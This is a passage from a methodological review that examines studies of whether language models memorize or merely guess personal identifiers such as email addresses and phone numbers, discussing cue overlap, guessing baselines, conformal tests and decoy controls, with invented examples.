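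None of these studies compared the model's correct answers with those of a guesser, or with its answers about people outside the training data.

Shao and colleagues searched the training data for places where the exact wording of the prompt, including the name, came directly before the address. They found such places for 40 of the 109 correct answers. Removing those 40 left 69 and lowered the rate from 3.31% to 2.09%. They consider this remainder a measure of association, meaning the model's ability to link a person to an address without reciting a passage.

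This subtraction removes the answers the model most likely recited and leaves in those it may have guessed from a pattern. It still helps interpret the earlier experiment. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the same header prompt again produced 40 correct answers, only 15 of which followed the exact wording in the training data. If about 6 of the 40 were guesses, as the unseen addresses suggest, at least 19 of the other 25 probably came from memory of text with different wording.

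Kim and colleagues found that, on average, the model gave a person's real identifier a higher probability than one that belonged to someone else in the test set. For email addresses, this comparison does almost nothing to rule out guessing. A model that has learned that addresses usually contain names will give ilse.varnholt a higher probability than tomas.reil after a prompt about Ilse, whether or not her address was in its training data.

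Their other results also suggest a good deal of guessing. The model got the local part right for 9.05% of people but the whole address for only 0.29%. *ProPILE* treats the higher figure as a sign of risk, because someone who has the local part only needs to find the domain. But the figure is weak evidence of memorization, because the local part is the half of the address that can be guessed from a name. Sometimes the domain can be guessed from the name too. In one example of a complete match, the model received the name and phone number of the Hotel Staubbach and produced an address with the local part "hotel" and the domain "staubbach.com".

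Another of their findings is harder to attribute to guessing. Adding a phone number to the name made complete email matches five times as common, although a phone number reveals little about how someone's email address is spelled. The number may have brought the prompt closer to a passage the model had memorized. It may also have helped the model infer the person's employer, if the training data included colleagues with similar office numbers. Testing the same prompts on people outside the training data would help to separate these explanations.

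### As many guesses as queries

If a model gets many attempts at an address, the simple rule should get as many guesses. When the prompt includes Brackwater's domain, ten guesses are enough to try every common arrangement of Ilse's name. A model that gets her address right at least once in ten attempts therefore does no better than a rule that lists those arrangements.

Nakka and colleagues tested 308 people, only one per domain, so that the attacks could not benefit from shared domains. With name queries and random sampling, the best single query found the addresses of 8 people (2.6%). When they counted a person as exposed if any of 256 queries, 64 for each of four prompts, produced the right address, the total rose to 43 people (14.0%). This is the source of their statement that extraction can increase fivefold. Part of the increase comes from the low starting point. A single query with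 greedy decoding found 3.9%, and the increase from there is less than fourfold.

Nakka and colleagues conclude that single queries underestimate leakage, but extra attempts also help a guesser. A program that guesses once per person and always uses the same domain can get at most one of the 308 people right, or 0.3%. With 256 guesses per person and a list of all 308 domains, it could combine the first initial and surname with 256 of the domains, which would include the right domain for 83% of the people. If that format is right as often as it was for Huang and colleagues' rule (15.75%), the program would find about 13% of the addresses, close to the model's 14.0%.

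This guesser has an unrealistic advantage, because an outsider would not have the list of domains. With only a list of popular email providers, it would find very few people, since the test includes just one person per provider. The baseline could lie anywhere between almost zero and about 13%, depending on what information the guesser has. Running the same 256 queries on the same model for people outside the training data would avoid having to choose that information. If researchers use a guessing program instead, it should get one guess for each different address the model produced, because random sampling often repeats an answer.

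*ProPILE* includes a measure that estimates the effect of repeated queries without running them. It counts a person as exposed within k queries if the model gives their identifier a probability above 1/k. The probability of 0.26 in the earlier example is above 1/4, so Ilse would count as exposed within four queries, even if the model had only followed the company's convention.

Repeated queries are less of a problem for phone numbers, because 256 guesses at seven digits succeed only about 0.003% of the time. Nakka and colleagues asked for the phone numbers of 436 people by name. The best single query got one number right (0.2%) and 256 queries got two (0.5%), so the increase means very little. With the original text in the prompt, the success rate rose from 4.1% to 11.7%. Blind guessing can't explain that result, but copying digits from a similar number in the prompt might.

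In practice, a model can produce an address without revealing it. Nakka and colleagues point out that the outputs of 256 queries are only candidates, and an attacker still has to find out which one is right. The same is true of a list of guesses.

### Changing the words but keeping the clues

An experiment by Nazare and colleagues offers some evidence about guessing, though they did not design it for that purpose. They took 4,695 email addresses from the web pages in the Pile and gave each model the 200 tokens before each address. GPT-J completed 726 addresses. They then used another model to translate the prompts closely into French, Italian, Spanish and German, and GPT-J completed between 108 and 121 addresses in each language.

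They interpret the addresses that survive translation as memorized content that crosses from one language to another. To check that the models had not seen the translations, they searched the web for 200 translations per type of identifier and found no matches. This does not rule out guessing, because a close translation keeps the names, company names and web addresses from which a model can build the email address. The 108 to 121 surviving addresses may include many such guesses.

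Rewording the prompts in English had a similar effect to translation. For email addresses and Twitter handles, the number of correct answers fell to between a quarter and a third of the original. Guesses based on a name and a company should be almost as accurate after the surrounding text changes, so the drop suggests that most of the original correct answers depended on the exact wording, as memorized text would. Paraphrasing is only a rough control, because it may also remove a useful clue or make an email address a less natural continuation.

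Models with more multilingual training kept more of their correct answers when the prompts were translated. Qwen2.5 7B completed 328 email addresses in English and between 193 and 227 in translation. Nazare and colleagues attribute this to internal representations that the languages share. But a model that reads French well is also better at using clues in a French prompt, so guessing could produce the same pattern. Guessing explains the phone number results less well. Llama 3.2 3B completed 388 numbers in English and 111 in French, which is too many for blind guessing, although some of the prompts may have contained similar numbers.

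The developers of Llama and Qwen have not published their training data, so no one can confirm that these models were trained on the web pages in the test. Nazare and colleagues infer from the models' correct answers that the training data probably included at least some of those pages. For email addresses, that inference requires an estimate of how many addresses a model could complete without having been trained on the page.

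## Keeping clues out of the prompt

A model can copy or piece together an identifier, such as an email address, from its prompt, so Luo and colleagues accept a correct answer as evidence of memorization only if the prompt contains little of the identifier. They call memorization that passes this test "cue-resistant." They apply the test to three multilingual models and conclude that most reported leakage of personal identifiers comes from clues in the prompt. Their data support this conclusion for the correct answers those models gave, but don't show how much the models had memorized.

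### Measuring the clues

Their measure, cue overlap, is the share of an identifier that can be read off the prompt in one piece:

cue overlap = length of the longest common substring ÷ length of the identifier

The longest common substring is the longest unbroken run of characters shared by the prompt and the identifier. Before looking for it, Luo and colleagues convert both to lower case and keep only letters and digits, or only digits for phone numbers. An overlap of 1 means that the prompt contains the whole identifier, and 0 means that the two share no characters.

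For email addresses, they drop the ending, such as .com, and calculate the overlap separately for the local part and the domain. They then average the two, weighted by length:

email overlap = (local length × local overlap + domain length × domain overlap) ÷ (local length + domain length)

For the prompt "The email of Ilse Varnholt is" and the address ilse.varnholt@brackwater.example, the local part has an overlap of 1 because all 12 of its letters appear in a row in the prompt, ignoring the dot and spaces. The longest run that the 10-letter domain, "brackwater", shares with the prompt is one letter, so its overlap is 0.1. The overlap for the whole address is (12 × 1 + 10 × 0.1) ÷ 22, or 0.59. If the prompt also named Brackwater Instruments, the overlap would be 1.

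The same prompt gives these values for other addresses Ilse might have:

| Address | Local part | Domain | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ilse.varnholt at Brackwater | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| ivarnholt at Brackwater | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| bluefinch at Brackwater | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| ilse.varnholt at Gmail | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.94 |

The Gmail address has the highest overlap because the word "email" in the prompt happens to contain four of the five letters of "gmail".

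Luo and colleagues then calculate the hit rate for cases with little overlap. For a chosen limit τ,

HR(τ) = correct answers with overlap of at most τ ÷ all tested identifiers with overlap of at most τ

A limit of 0.3 would keep the address with "bluefinch" in the test and exclude the other three, whether or not the model got them right.

A low overlap makes guessing less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the measure compares only letters and digits and so misses some clues. It gives the local part varnholt.ilse an overlap of 0.75, although the prompt contains both names. If the prompt spelled Ilse's name in Cyrillic, the overlap could be zero, but a model that can transliterate could still work out the address. A colleague's address in the prompt would reveal the company's convention without raising the overlap of Ilse's local part.

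### Results in 32 languages

The three models have 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues took their test cases from mC4, a huge multilingual collection of web pages. They chose passages that contained an email address, a phone number and a person's name. This gave them about 48,750 cases in 32 languages, from 109 in Malayalam to 2,000 in each of 16 languages. The models used greedy decoding and could generate up to 15 tokens.

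The selected addresses were probably easier to guess than average. When a passage named several people, Luo and colleagues kept it only if one name clearly belonged to the address, for instance because it matched the local part. This rule favors local parts built from names over ones like "bluefinch". The limit of 15 tokens may have had a similar effect, since unusual strings tend to split into more tokens than common names.

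With prefix completion, the largest model correctly produced 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 113 phone numbers (0.23%). Overlap averaged 0.90 for the correct email addresses and 0.50 for the incorrect ones. French accounted for 59 of the 113 phone numbers, which Luo and colleagues attribute to many near-duplicate numbers in the French data.

Differences between languages fit the idea that the model was copying. Out of 2,000 email addresses per language, it completed 67 in Swedish and 65 in Finnish, but only seven in Russian and none in Ukrainian. Russian and Ukrainian text usually spells names in Cyrillic, which gives the model fewer letters to copy into an address. The alphabet can't be the whole explanation, though, because Polish uses Latin letters and the model completed only seven of 1,870 Polish addresses.

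Name queries succeeded even less often. Luo and colleagues asked for each person's email address with six prompts, three that gave only the name and three that added the phone number. The largest model answered correctly 172 times, or about 0.06% of the time. Of these answers, 143 (83%) were Gmail addresses, and on average the prompt already contained 95% of the text before the @. The Gmail share was also close to 80% for the other two models.

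These answers do not look like recall. If the model had memorized the addresses, the original text should have helped it produce them. Yet of the email addresses it got right when given a name, it also got only three right when given the original text that preceded them. Two of those three were name-based Gmail addresses. The few phone numbers that the models got right were all in Russian, and in every case the email address in the prompt contained the digits.

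Rewording the prompts changed the number of correct guesses considerably. When Luo and colleagues switched from prompts in the language of each test case to English prompts throughout, the largest model's correct Gmail answers rose from 143 to 273, while its correct answers at other domains rose only from 29 to 34. They suggest that the word "email" pushes the model toward Gmail. Among the English prompts without a phone number, one of the form "name: …, email:" produced 123 correct answers and "The email of … is" produced three. A baseline for name queries therefore has to use exactly the same wording as the test.

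### The comparison with unseen addresses

High overlap among the correct answers is not enough to show that the model guessed them, because it might have memorized those addresses even though the prompt also contained clues. Luo and colleagues provide stronger evidence with 16,826 cases from outside the training data. They used the same languages and prepared the cases in the same way, then removed any email addresses that also occurred in the training data.

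The two groups had almost the same hit rates at every level of overlap, for both prefix completion and name queries. The probability the model assigned to the correct identifier also rose with overlap in the same way in both groups. When the prompt contained only a name, a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher overlap than a randomly chosen wrong one about 91% of the time, whether or not the case came from the training data. This is the comparison that changes the person, and it also accounts for differences in how much the prompt reveals.

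Some memorization could still go unnoticed. If both groups had a success rate of about 1.08%, the 95% interval for the difference would extend about 0.18 percentage points either way, so memorization could explain up to about a sixth of the correct answers.

A larger problem is that many of the training cases may not have been in the models' training data. The two larger models come from *mGPT* (Shliazhko, Fenogenova and colleagues, 2022) and were trained on Wikipedia and part of mC4, a multilingual web collection. Removing duplicates and low-quality pages left 442 billion characters of web text. The full mC4 collection contains 6.3 trillion tokens (*mT5*, Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020). Even if every token were a single character, the models would have been trained on only about 7% of it. At a more typical four characters per token, the share is less than 2%.

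The share could be much higher for languages with little text on the web, but lower for pages with contact details. Shliazhko and colleagues filtered the pages with a classifier that used Wikipedia articles as its examples of good text, and lists of names and phone numbers don't look much like Wikipedia.

If most of the supposed members were non-members, the two groups would get similar results however much the model had memorized. Suppose 2% of the 48,750 cases, or 975, were in the training data, and the model had memorized 5% of those, none of which it could have guessed. That would add about 49 correct answers and raise the hit rate by 0.1 percentage points, which is well within the margin of error.

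mGPT completed the unseen addresses about as often as the others, so clues and common patterns are enough to produce a hit rate of about 1% on pages like these. If nearly all the cases were unseen, 1.08% is a good estimate of the baseline. But the comparison can't show that mGPT memorized few of the addresses it was trained on, because the test may have included very few of them.

### What the overlap limit leaves out

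An overlap limit excludes guessable addresses from the test, even ones the model has memorized. Suppose Ilse's address appeared on 50 web pages and the model had memorized it. If the prompt gave her name and employer, the overlap would be 1 and the address would not count. The restricted hit rate therefore measures how often a model recovers identifiers that are hard to guess. It can't be used to estimate how many identifiers the model memorized overall, because addresses built from names may occur more or less often in the training data than other addresses.

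The limit is more useful for finding individual cases of memorization. In the results by language, a few correct prefix completions had very little overlap. The 13-billion-parameter model completed an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33. The 1.3-billion-parameter model completed a Lithuanian phone number with an overlap of zero. There may be others, because the results give only the average overlap for languages with several correct answers.

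If the English number has ten digits, the prompt contained at most two of them in a row. The chance of blindly guessing the other eight is 1 in 100 million, so the model very probably got the number from its training data. The number may not have been private, though, since a widely advertised hotline or a placeholder such as 123-456-7890 would be just as easy to memorize.

The largest model also completed a Belarusian email address with an overlap of zero, meaning the prompt contained none of the letters or digits in the address. This would happen if the prompt were written entirely in Cyrillic. The model may have memorized the address or transliterated a name, and someone would have to read the prompt to find out which.

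These few cases come from modest models. The largest has 13 billion parameters, and Shliazhko and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens across 61 languages. It completed 527 email addresses, while the 1.3-billion-parameter version completed 364. Larger models generally memorize more, but they are also better at using clues, so the increase could come from either. Luo and colleagues also found little leakage with membership inference and with open-ended requests for contact details, but they tested the same models.

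### The same test on Enron addresses

To check their conclusion against earlier work, Luo and colleagues also tested GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on Enron email addresses. GPT-J's developers trained it on the Pile, so there is much less doubt that these addresses were in its training data.

With prefix completion, GPT-J produced 333 correct addresses (0.95%). The average overlap was 0.77 for correct answers and 0.55 for wrong ones. Luo and colleagues read through the correct cases and found that the overlap came mainly from the names of people and organizations.

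The 0.95% can't be compared directly with the 8.80% that Huang and colleagues reported for a smaller model. At a rate of 0.95%, 333 correct answers imply about 35,000 prompts, over ten times the 3,238 addresses in Huang and colleagues' test. Luo and colleagues must have used many more addresses or several prompts per address.

Name queries with four different prompts produced 28 correct answers, or 0.21%, which implies that 3,333 people were queried. Half of the 28 addresses were at general email providers such as Hotmail, and for these the prompt contained on average 98% of the local part (the text before the @). Guessing is a good explanation for this half, because Hotmail addresses are common in the Enron data.

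The other 14 are harder to explain. The prompt contained 92% of the local part on average, but the model also had to supply a domain that was not an obvious choice. As with Huang and colleagues' name queries, it may have recalled the whole address or only the person's employer.

This rerun shows that correct answers tend to come from prompts with more clues, but because it did not include a comparison with unseen addresses, it does not show how many of those answers GPT-J would have produced without training on the addresses. The difference in overlap between correct and wrong answers is also about half as large as for the 13-billion-parameter multilingual model (0.22 compared with 0.40). The rerun is therefore weaker evidence than the multilingual test, although it uses the corpus on which several of the best-known leakage rates are based.

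The evidence does not support extending the conclusion to published leakage rates in general. Huang and colleagues did compare Enron addresses with unseen ones, and the difference suggested that most of the few correct answers to name queries came from memory.

### A 13.6% leakage rate without a baseline

Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, report a much higher rate. They tested 483 identifiers from the Pile on Pythia-6.9B, a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on that collection, and it repeated 13.6% of them exactly. Each prompt was up to 80 tokens of the text before the identifier, and the model used greedy decoding.

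They found the identifiers with a program that searches for typical formats, then checked a sample of its results by hand. The rates differ greatly between types:

| Identifier | Tested | Repeated exactly | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 214 | 42 | 19.6% |
| IP address | 127 | 18 | 14.2% |
| US or Canadian phone number | 61 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Same, with the country code +1 | 81 | 4 | 4.9% |

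The overall rate depends on the sample's mix of identifier types. Phone numbers make up 29% of the sample, but less than 2% of the identifiers that Subramani and colleagues estimate the whole Pile contains. If the sample had the same mix as the Pile, the overall rate would be about 18%. Email and IP addresses account for 60 of the 66 identifiers that the model repeated, and both can be easy to guess or copy.

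Subramani and colleagues did not remove clues from the prompts. Their sample includes academic texts, where authors' names and universities often come just before their email addresses. A shorter prompt could still contain such clues, since ten tokens are enough for a name and the word "email".

The results for parts of addresses are ambiguous in the same way. Of the 214 email addresses, the model got the local part right for 56, the domain right for 66, and both right for 42. So 24 addresses had the right domain and the wrong local part. In those cases, the model may have copied the domain from the page, picked a common provider, or memorized the domain but not the local part.

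IP addresses identify devices on a network, and some are so common that a model can produce them without having memorized anything about a person. Many computers use 127.0.0.1 to refer to themselves, and many home routers use 192.168.1.1. The search program's rules do not exclude these addresses, although the manual check may have. Server logs also tend to repeat the same address line after line, so a model can easily copy it from the prompt.

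Blind guessing can't explain the six phone numbers, but copying from the prompt might. Cue overlap would help check this, and it can be calculated from the prompts and the identifiers without running the model again.

Besides exact matches, Subramani and colleagues calculate a similarity score:

score = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed to turn the output into the identifier ÷ length of the identifier)

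An output longer than the identifier gets the score of its best-matching stretch. For email addresses, even the smallest model, with 160 million parameters, averaged more than 0.3. That average is weak evidence of memorization because email addresses resemble each other. If the model answered a prompt about Ilse with her colleague's address, tomas.reil@brackwater.example, the output would score at least 0.59 but reveal nothing about her except her employer's domain.

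Subramani and colleagues did not compare the model's results with results for unseen identifiers or from a guessing program. The 13.6% rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of these identifiers that the model had memorized and repeated in this test. They interpret the higher rates of larger models as increasing memorization. Exact matches for email addresses rose from 2.3% in the smallest model to 19.6% in the largest, but better copying could also have contributed to this increase.

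Their tests of Pythia-6.9B at several points during training could serve as a rough control. The average similarity score stayed about the same from step 70,000 to the final step, 143,000. Pythia models go through the Pile roughly once, so at step 70,000 the model had not yet seen about half of the test passages. If the score depended mainly on having seen the passage, it should have risen noticeably during the second half of training.

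The average score did not rise, which suggests that much of it comes from clues and common patterns. This result is less informative about the 66 exact matches, because the average also gives credit for partial similarity and could stay flat even if a few dozen answers changed. The model may also have seen some of the identifiers earlier in other documents.

The order of the Pythia models' training data is public, so researchers could take the model at step 70,000 and compare its exact matches for passages it was already trained on with those for passages later in the training order. Both groups would come from the same collection and use the same kind of prompt, and no other model would need to be trained. Researchers would still have to exclude identifiers that also appear elsewhere in the first half of the data, and they would need far more than 483 identifiers to detect a small difference.

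## Matched controls and decoys in recent models

Telling whether a model has memorized a particular address is harder than estimating how many it has memorized overall. Cooper and colleagues propose a conformal test, which compares a string with a pool of controls and limits how often the tester will wrongly claim memorization. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, use a simpler check on much larger models. Along with real people's addresses, they ask for those of invented people, which serve as decoys because a model can only get them right by guessing. Both methods work only if the comparison addresses are about as easy to guess as the real ones.

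### The conformal test step by step

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model memorized Ilse Varnholt's address. The test has four steps.

1. Choose controls. The researchers find N people who resemble Ilse in everything that affects how guessable their addresses are, but whose addresses were not in the training data.
2. Score the controls. They give the model the same kind of prompt about each person and record the probability it assigns to the correct address.
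3. Set the threshold. They choose a false-positive rate α before seeing any scores, and calculate K = α × (N + 1), rounded down. The threshold is the Kth-highest control score.
4. Test the candidate. They score Ilse's address in the same way, and claim memorization only if it scores above the threshold.

With 999 controls and a false-positive rate of 1%, K is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, so Ilse's address must beat the tenth-highest control score. The same rule can be written as a p-value:

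p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) ÷ (N + 1)

The researchers claim memorization if p is at most α. If nine controls score at least as high as Ilse's address, p is 10/1,000, or 1%, which just meets the threshold, but with ten such controls p is too high.

In the earlier example, the model gave Ilse's address a probability of 0.26. If 431 of the 999 controls score 0.26 or more, p is 0.432, and the researchers have no reason to think that the model memorized the address.

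If Ilse's address was not in the training data, its score is drawn from the same source as the control scores. It is therefore equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000 scores, so its chance of being in the top ten is 10 in 1,000. This is true however the scores are distributed. But with N controls, p can never be smaller than 1/(N + 1), so researchers who want a stricter test need more controls.

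The choice of pool can decide the result. Suppose Ilse's address were ilse.varnholt7, and the model gave it a probability of 0.30. In a pool of mostly firstname.lastname addresses, 420 controls might score at least that high, and p would be 0.421. In a pool of 999 addresses that all contain an unexplained digit, perhaps three would score that high, and p would be 0.004. The second pool is the right one, provided the researchers sort addresses by form before they look at the scores.

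### What the guarantee needs and what it leaves out

The guarantee holds only if the controls are true non-members and their scores are exchangeable with the candidate's, meaning that a candidate from outside the training data would look like any other control. Violating one condition has the opposite effect of violating the other.

If some controls were in the training data after all, they tend to score high and raise the threshold, so the test misses memorized strings. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among 5,000 Wikipedia controls. In their strictest test, which allows a false-positive rate of 0.02%, removing the 12 raised the measured memorization rate from 0.44% to 3.06%. If the controls are harder to guess than the candidates, the threshold is too low and the test produces false claims of memorization. This second error is more serious for addresses, because guesses are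 then mistaken for leaks.

The guaranteed false-positive rate is also an average over all the control pools the researchers might have drawn. With 999 controls and a target of 1%, the true rate for any one pool will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%.

A string that fails the test may still be memorized. The model might produce it when given a different prompt, or it might have memorized an address that it could also have guessed. The test limits false claims of memorization but does not estimate how much memorization it misses.

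The 1% limit applies to each address separately, so researchers who test 1,000 addresses that were never in the training data should expect about ten false claims. Cooper and colleagues calculate that keeping the chance of even one false claim among 5,000 candidates below 0.1% would require about five million controls.

A more practical goal is to limit the share of claims that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and finding the largest r for which the rth p-value is at most r × δ ÷ (number of candidates), where δ is the share of false claims the researchers will accept. They then claim memorization for the first r candidates. With 1,000 candidates, 999 controls and δ = 10%, ten addresses would pass together if each beat every control. The procedure requires scores without ties, so it can't be used with greedy decoding, where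 every score is 0 or 1. Cooper and colleagues did not use it.

### Why short strings are difficult

In the Wikipedia experiment with OLMo 2 32B described earlier, guessing could explain about 24% of the ten-token matches. The table adds the results of the conformal test. The false-positive floor is the rate at which the test flags unseen passages.

| | 10 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Members reproduced with greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
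| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to pass at a 0.1% false-positive rate | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Members that pass, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The floor for 50 tokens comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the training cutoff, so even this small figure is too high.

The last two rows use probabilities instead of greedy decoding. At ten tokens, the model can predict so much unseen text that a passage must have a probability above 0.95 to pass. At 50 tokens, a probability of about one in 110,000 is enough. The longer passages therefore provide more evidence of memorization, although the model reproduces far fewer of them.

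With greedy decoding, members are 5.7 percentage points ahead of the controls at ten tokens, but only about one point ahead at the strict threshold. So the model probably memorized many short passages that researchers can't identify individually.

Email addresses are closer to the short case. Ilse's address in the earlier example has seven tokens, and the model can copy several of them from the prompt. With Wikipedia text, greedy decoding matched 65% of members and 58% of controls when the model had to supply a single token. The gap was widest at three tokens, at about ten points, but the false-positive floor at that length was about 22%.

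These figures can't be applied directly to addresses, because length is only a rough guide to how easy something is to guess. A random phone number is short too, but a model has almost no chance of guessing it. The thresholds for phone numbers and work addresses each have to come from other data of the same type.

Detectable memorization of short strings does not always increase with model size. Cooper and colleagues repeated the test with plain sampling on OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. At a false-positive rate of about 0.08%, the rates for ten-token strings were 1.16%, 1.74% and 1.18%, respectively. Larger models are also better at predicting unseen text, which raises the threshold for detecting memorization.

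A model may print many name-based addresses that it never memorized, but long texts can create the opposite problem, where it may almost never print a passage that it did memorize. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors. By this standard, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book was likely to appear within 100,000 tries.

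### Earlier studies with looser controls

Cooper and colleagues also review earlier claims about memorization and conclude that most researchers treated controls as an informal check, if they ran any. For example, *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* compared 10,000 passages of Enron email with 10,000 emails that the model, Pythia 2.8B, had not seen. The unseen emails came from a 2007 dataset for testing spam filters, which mixes spam with legitimate messages. For 4.4% of the Enron passages and 0.3% of the unseen ones, the model had at least a 90% chance of producing the passage within 500,000 tries.

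That gap is too wide to be sampling error, and guessing 50 tokens exactly is hard. But the two collections are poorly matched. Office email probably contains more signatures, legal notices and quoted replies than a collection that includes spam, and a model might continue these correctly without having memorized the message. The comparison is also weak evidence about addresses, since it tests whole passages.

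A control that is too hard can make a faulty method look sound. Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) counted a text as memorized if they could find a prompt shorter than the text that made the model produce it. They tested this method on random strings and recent news sentences, but not with the models they used for their main results. Cooper and colleagues tried a slightly relaxed version on Llama 2 13B. It "extracted" both a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

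Prompts can also supply the answer. Xinyue Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models detailed plot summaries and counted runs of five or more words that matched the original book. Cooper and colleagues object that a model could assemble such short runs from words in the summary, and that the study had no controls to show how often this happens. Name queries have the same weakness, which Luo and colleagues address by measuring how much the cues in the prompt overlap with the answer.

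Ken Liu and colleagues (2025) and Morris and colleagues (2025) concluded the opposite, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorization, because models can complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues reply that neither group removed near-duplicates, so some of the supposedly unseen text may have been in the data in a slightly different form. This objection is reasonable for long quotations, but the 1.84% floor shows that models can complete short strings that were not in their training data.

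### Enron addresses and decoys

Zhang and Mireshghallah tested whether further training on unrelated facts would make three instruction-tuned models reveal more memorized addresses. The models were Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B and DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters.

The training used reinforcement learning, in which a model answers questions, a program scores the answers, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The training set had 1,052 factual questions with short answers and contained no email addresses. It still somewhat resembled the test because the models practiced recalling short facts about people, such as a named person's date of birth in one example.

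For the test, Zhang and Mireshghallah collected names and enron.com addresses from message headers. They removed every address that fit one of six templates, including firstname.lastname and the first initial followed by the surname, and drew 200 of the rest. They asked the model for each address in five wordings and sampled ten answers to each wording, giving it up to 50 tries per person. They also made up 100 people with addresses such as a two- or three-letter piece of the name followed by a two-digit number.

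The table compares each model before the extra training with its best checkpoint afterwards. The last two columns show how many real Enron addresses the model listed when the prompt didn't name anyone.

| Model | Recovered before | Recovered after | Listed before | Listed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 of 200 (0.005) | 10 of 200 (0.050) | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 10 of 200 (0.050) | 27 of 200 (0.135) | 5 | 65 |
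| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 of 200 (0.155) | 74 of 200 (0.370) | 50 | 83 |

None of the models recovered a decoy. Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that the extra training helped the models recall real addresses and did not make them more likely to invent plausible ones.

With only 100 decoys, the true rate of correct guesses could be above zero even if the model gets no hits. A model that could guess 3% of such addresses would still miss all 100 about 5% of the time, and would guess about six of the 200 real addresses on average. This uncertainty hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3.1, which recovered 31 addresses before the extra training and 74 after it. But the single address Qwen3-8B recovered at first could easily have been a guess.

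The ten addresses that Qwen3-8B recovered later are better evidence. If real addresses and decoys were equally easy to guess, the chance that all ten hits would be real addresses is about 1.6%. That figure is somewhat too low because Zhang and Mireshghallah reported the best of several checkpoints.

### Why the decoys were too hard

The decoys were probably much harder to guess than the real addresses. For example, a decoy address for an invented person named Ilse Varnholt might be va47@enron.com. Nothing about Enron's real addresses would suggest that form, and even someone who knew it would have to guess the number. A model could answer every question about an invented person with a plausible firstname.lastname address and still recover no decoys. Zero decoy hits therefore can't show whether the extra training made the models more likely to invent addresses. Counting how often they gave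 any address for an invented person would show that.

Some of the 200 real addresses may have been fairly easy to guess. The six templates cover far fewer forms than the 28 patterns of Huang and colleagues, and leave out, for example, addresses based on a nickname or on a first initial and surname separated by a dot.

Middle initials are another likely gap in the filter. *An Email Attachment is Worth a Thousand Words, or Is It?* (2017) shows one Enron employee's address in several forms, including one with a middle initial. If a header gave only the person's first name and surname, the filter would not classify that form as a template. A guesser with 50 tries could still go through all 26 possible initials.

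The Library of Congress record says the corpus's curators built some addresses from recipients' names, and some of the 200 may also be among these. A model might have learned the curators' rule from other examples.

Guessing is unlikely to explain most of DeepSeek-V3.1's results. The model recovered 37% of the addresses in a set that excluded the most common forms, and many of the remaining addresses must contain something that can't be inferred from the name. But the decoys don't give a useful estimate of how many it guessed, so 37% is an upper limit on the share it recalled from memory.

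The increase from 31 to 74 is stronger evidence of memorization than either figure alone, because the model could have made the same guesses before and after the extra training. DeepSeek-V3.1 also refused to answer at the same rate, 8.78%. The remaining alternative explanation is that the training made the model better at guessing.

*Sleeping Secrets* reports an experiment that addresses this possibility, though with a much smaller model, GPT-2 Medium, and a different kind of training. A version of the model that had seen 100 Enron addresses during training produced 42 of them, while a matched version that had not seen them produced 13. The researchers then gave both versions the same further training, using name-address pairs that the exposed version had generated. After that, the exposed version produced 63 of the addresses, and the other still produced 13.

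The extra training thus made memorized addresses easier to recover without improving the guesses. This makes the same explanation more plausible for DeepSeek-V3.1 but does not test it directly. The experiment also shows how much the choice of control matters. The guessing rate was 13% (95% interval about 8% to 21%) with real Enron addresses and zero with numbered decoys. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the 100 addresses in *Sleeping Secrets* had not been filtered for common templates.

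### Addresses listed without a name

Zhang and Mireshghallah's open-ended request names no one, which they argue avoids the problem of clues in the prompt. But it does name Enron, and a model that has learned the company's address format can produce genuine addresses by applying it to names. Some of those names may come from news reports about Enron's executives, and others may just be common. HGX Team's *email Enron*, a network built from the corpus, contains 84,172 addresses, so a common first name and surname in the right format has a reasonable chance of matching one.

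After the extra training, the share of DeepSeek-V3.1's listed addresses that were genuine hardly changed, going from 82.0% to 82.2%. Zhang and Mireshghallah take this as evidence against fabrication. Judging by the percentages, the model listed about 61 addresses before the training and 101 afterwards. The number of genuine addresses therefore rose from about 50 to 83, and the number not found in the corpus rose from about 11 to 18.

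A simple check would be to pair each first name in the model's list with another person's surname from the list and count how many of the resulting addresses are real. If few are, lucky combinations of common names can't explain the 82%. The model must then have memorized who worked at Enron, but it could still have built the addresses from the names. The strongest evidence that it memorized the addresses themselves would be listed addresses that break the usual format, because addresses that follow a template were removed from the 200 test addresses but do not appear to have been removed from this count.

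### Matching controls to name-based addresses

Good controls for name-based addresses usually have to come from the same employer, like the Brackwater newcomer in the earlier example. Not every newcomer is suitable, as these invented cases show.

| Possible control for Ilse | Local part | Suitability |
|---|---|---|
| Marit Oldenkamp, a new Brackwater employee | marit.oldenkamp | Good match |
| John Smith, a new Brackwater employee | john.smith4 | Too hard to guess, because earlier John Smiths took the simpler addresses |
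| Tomas Reil, a longtime Brackwater employee | tomas.reil | Possibly in the training data |
| A new employee of a little-known company | Same form as Ilse's | Too hard to guess if the model never learned that company's convention |
| An invented Brackwater employee | ol47 | Too hard to guess, because the company does not use this form |

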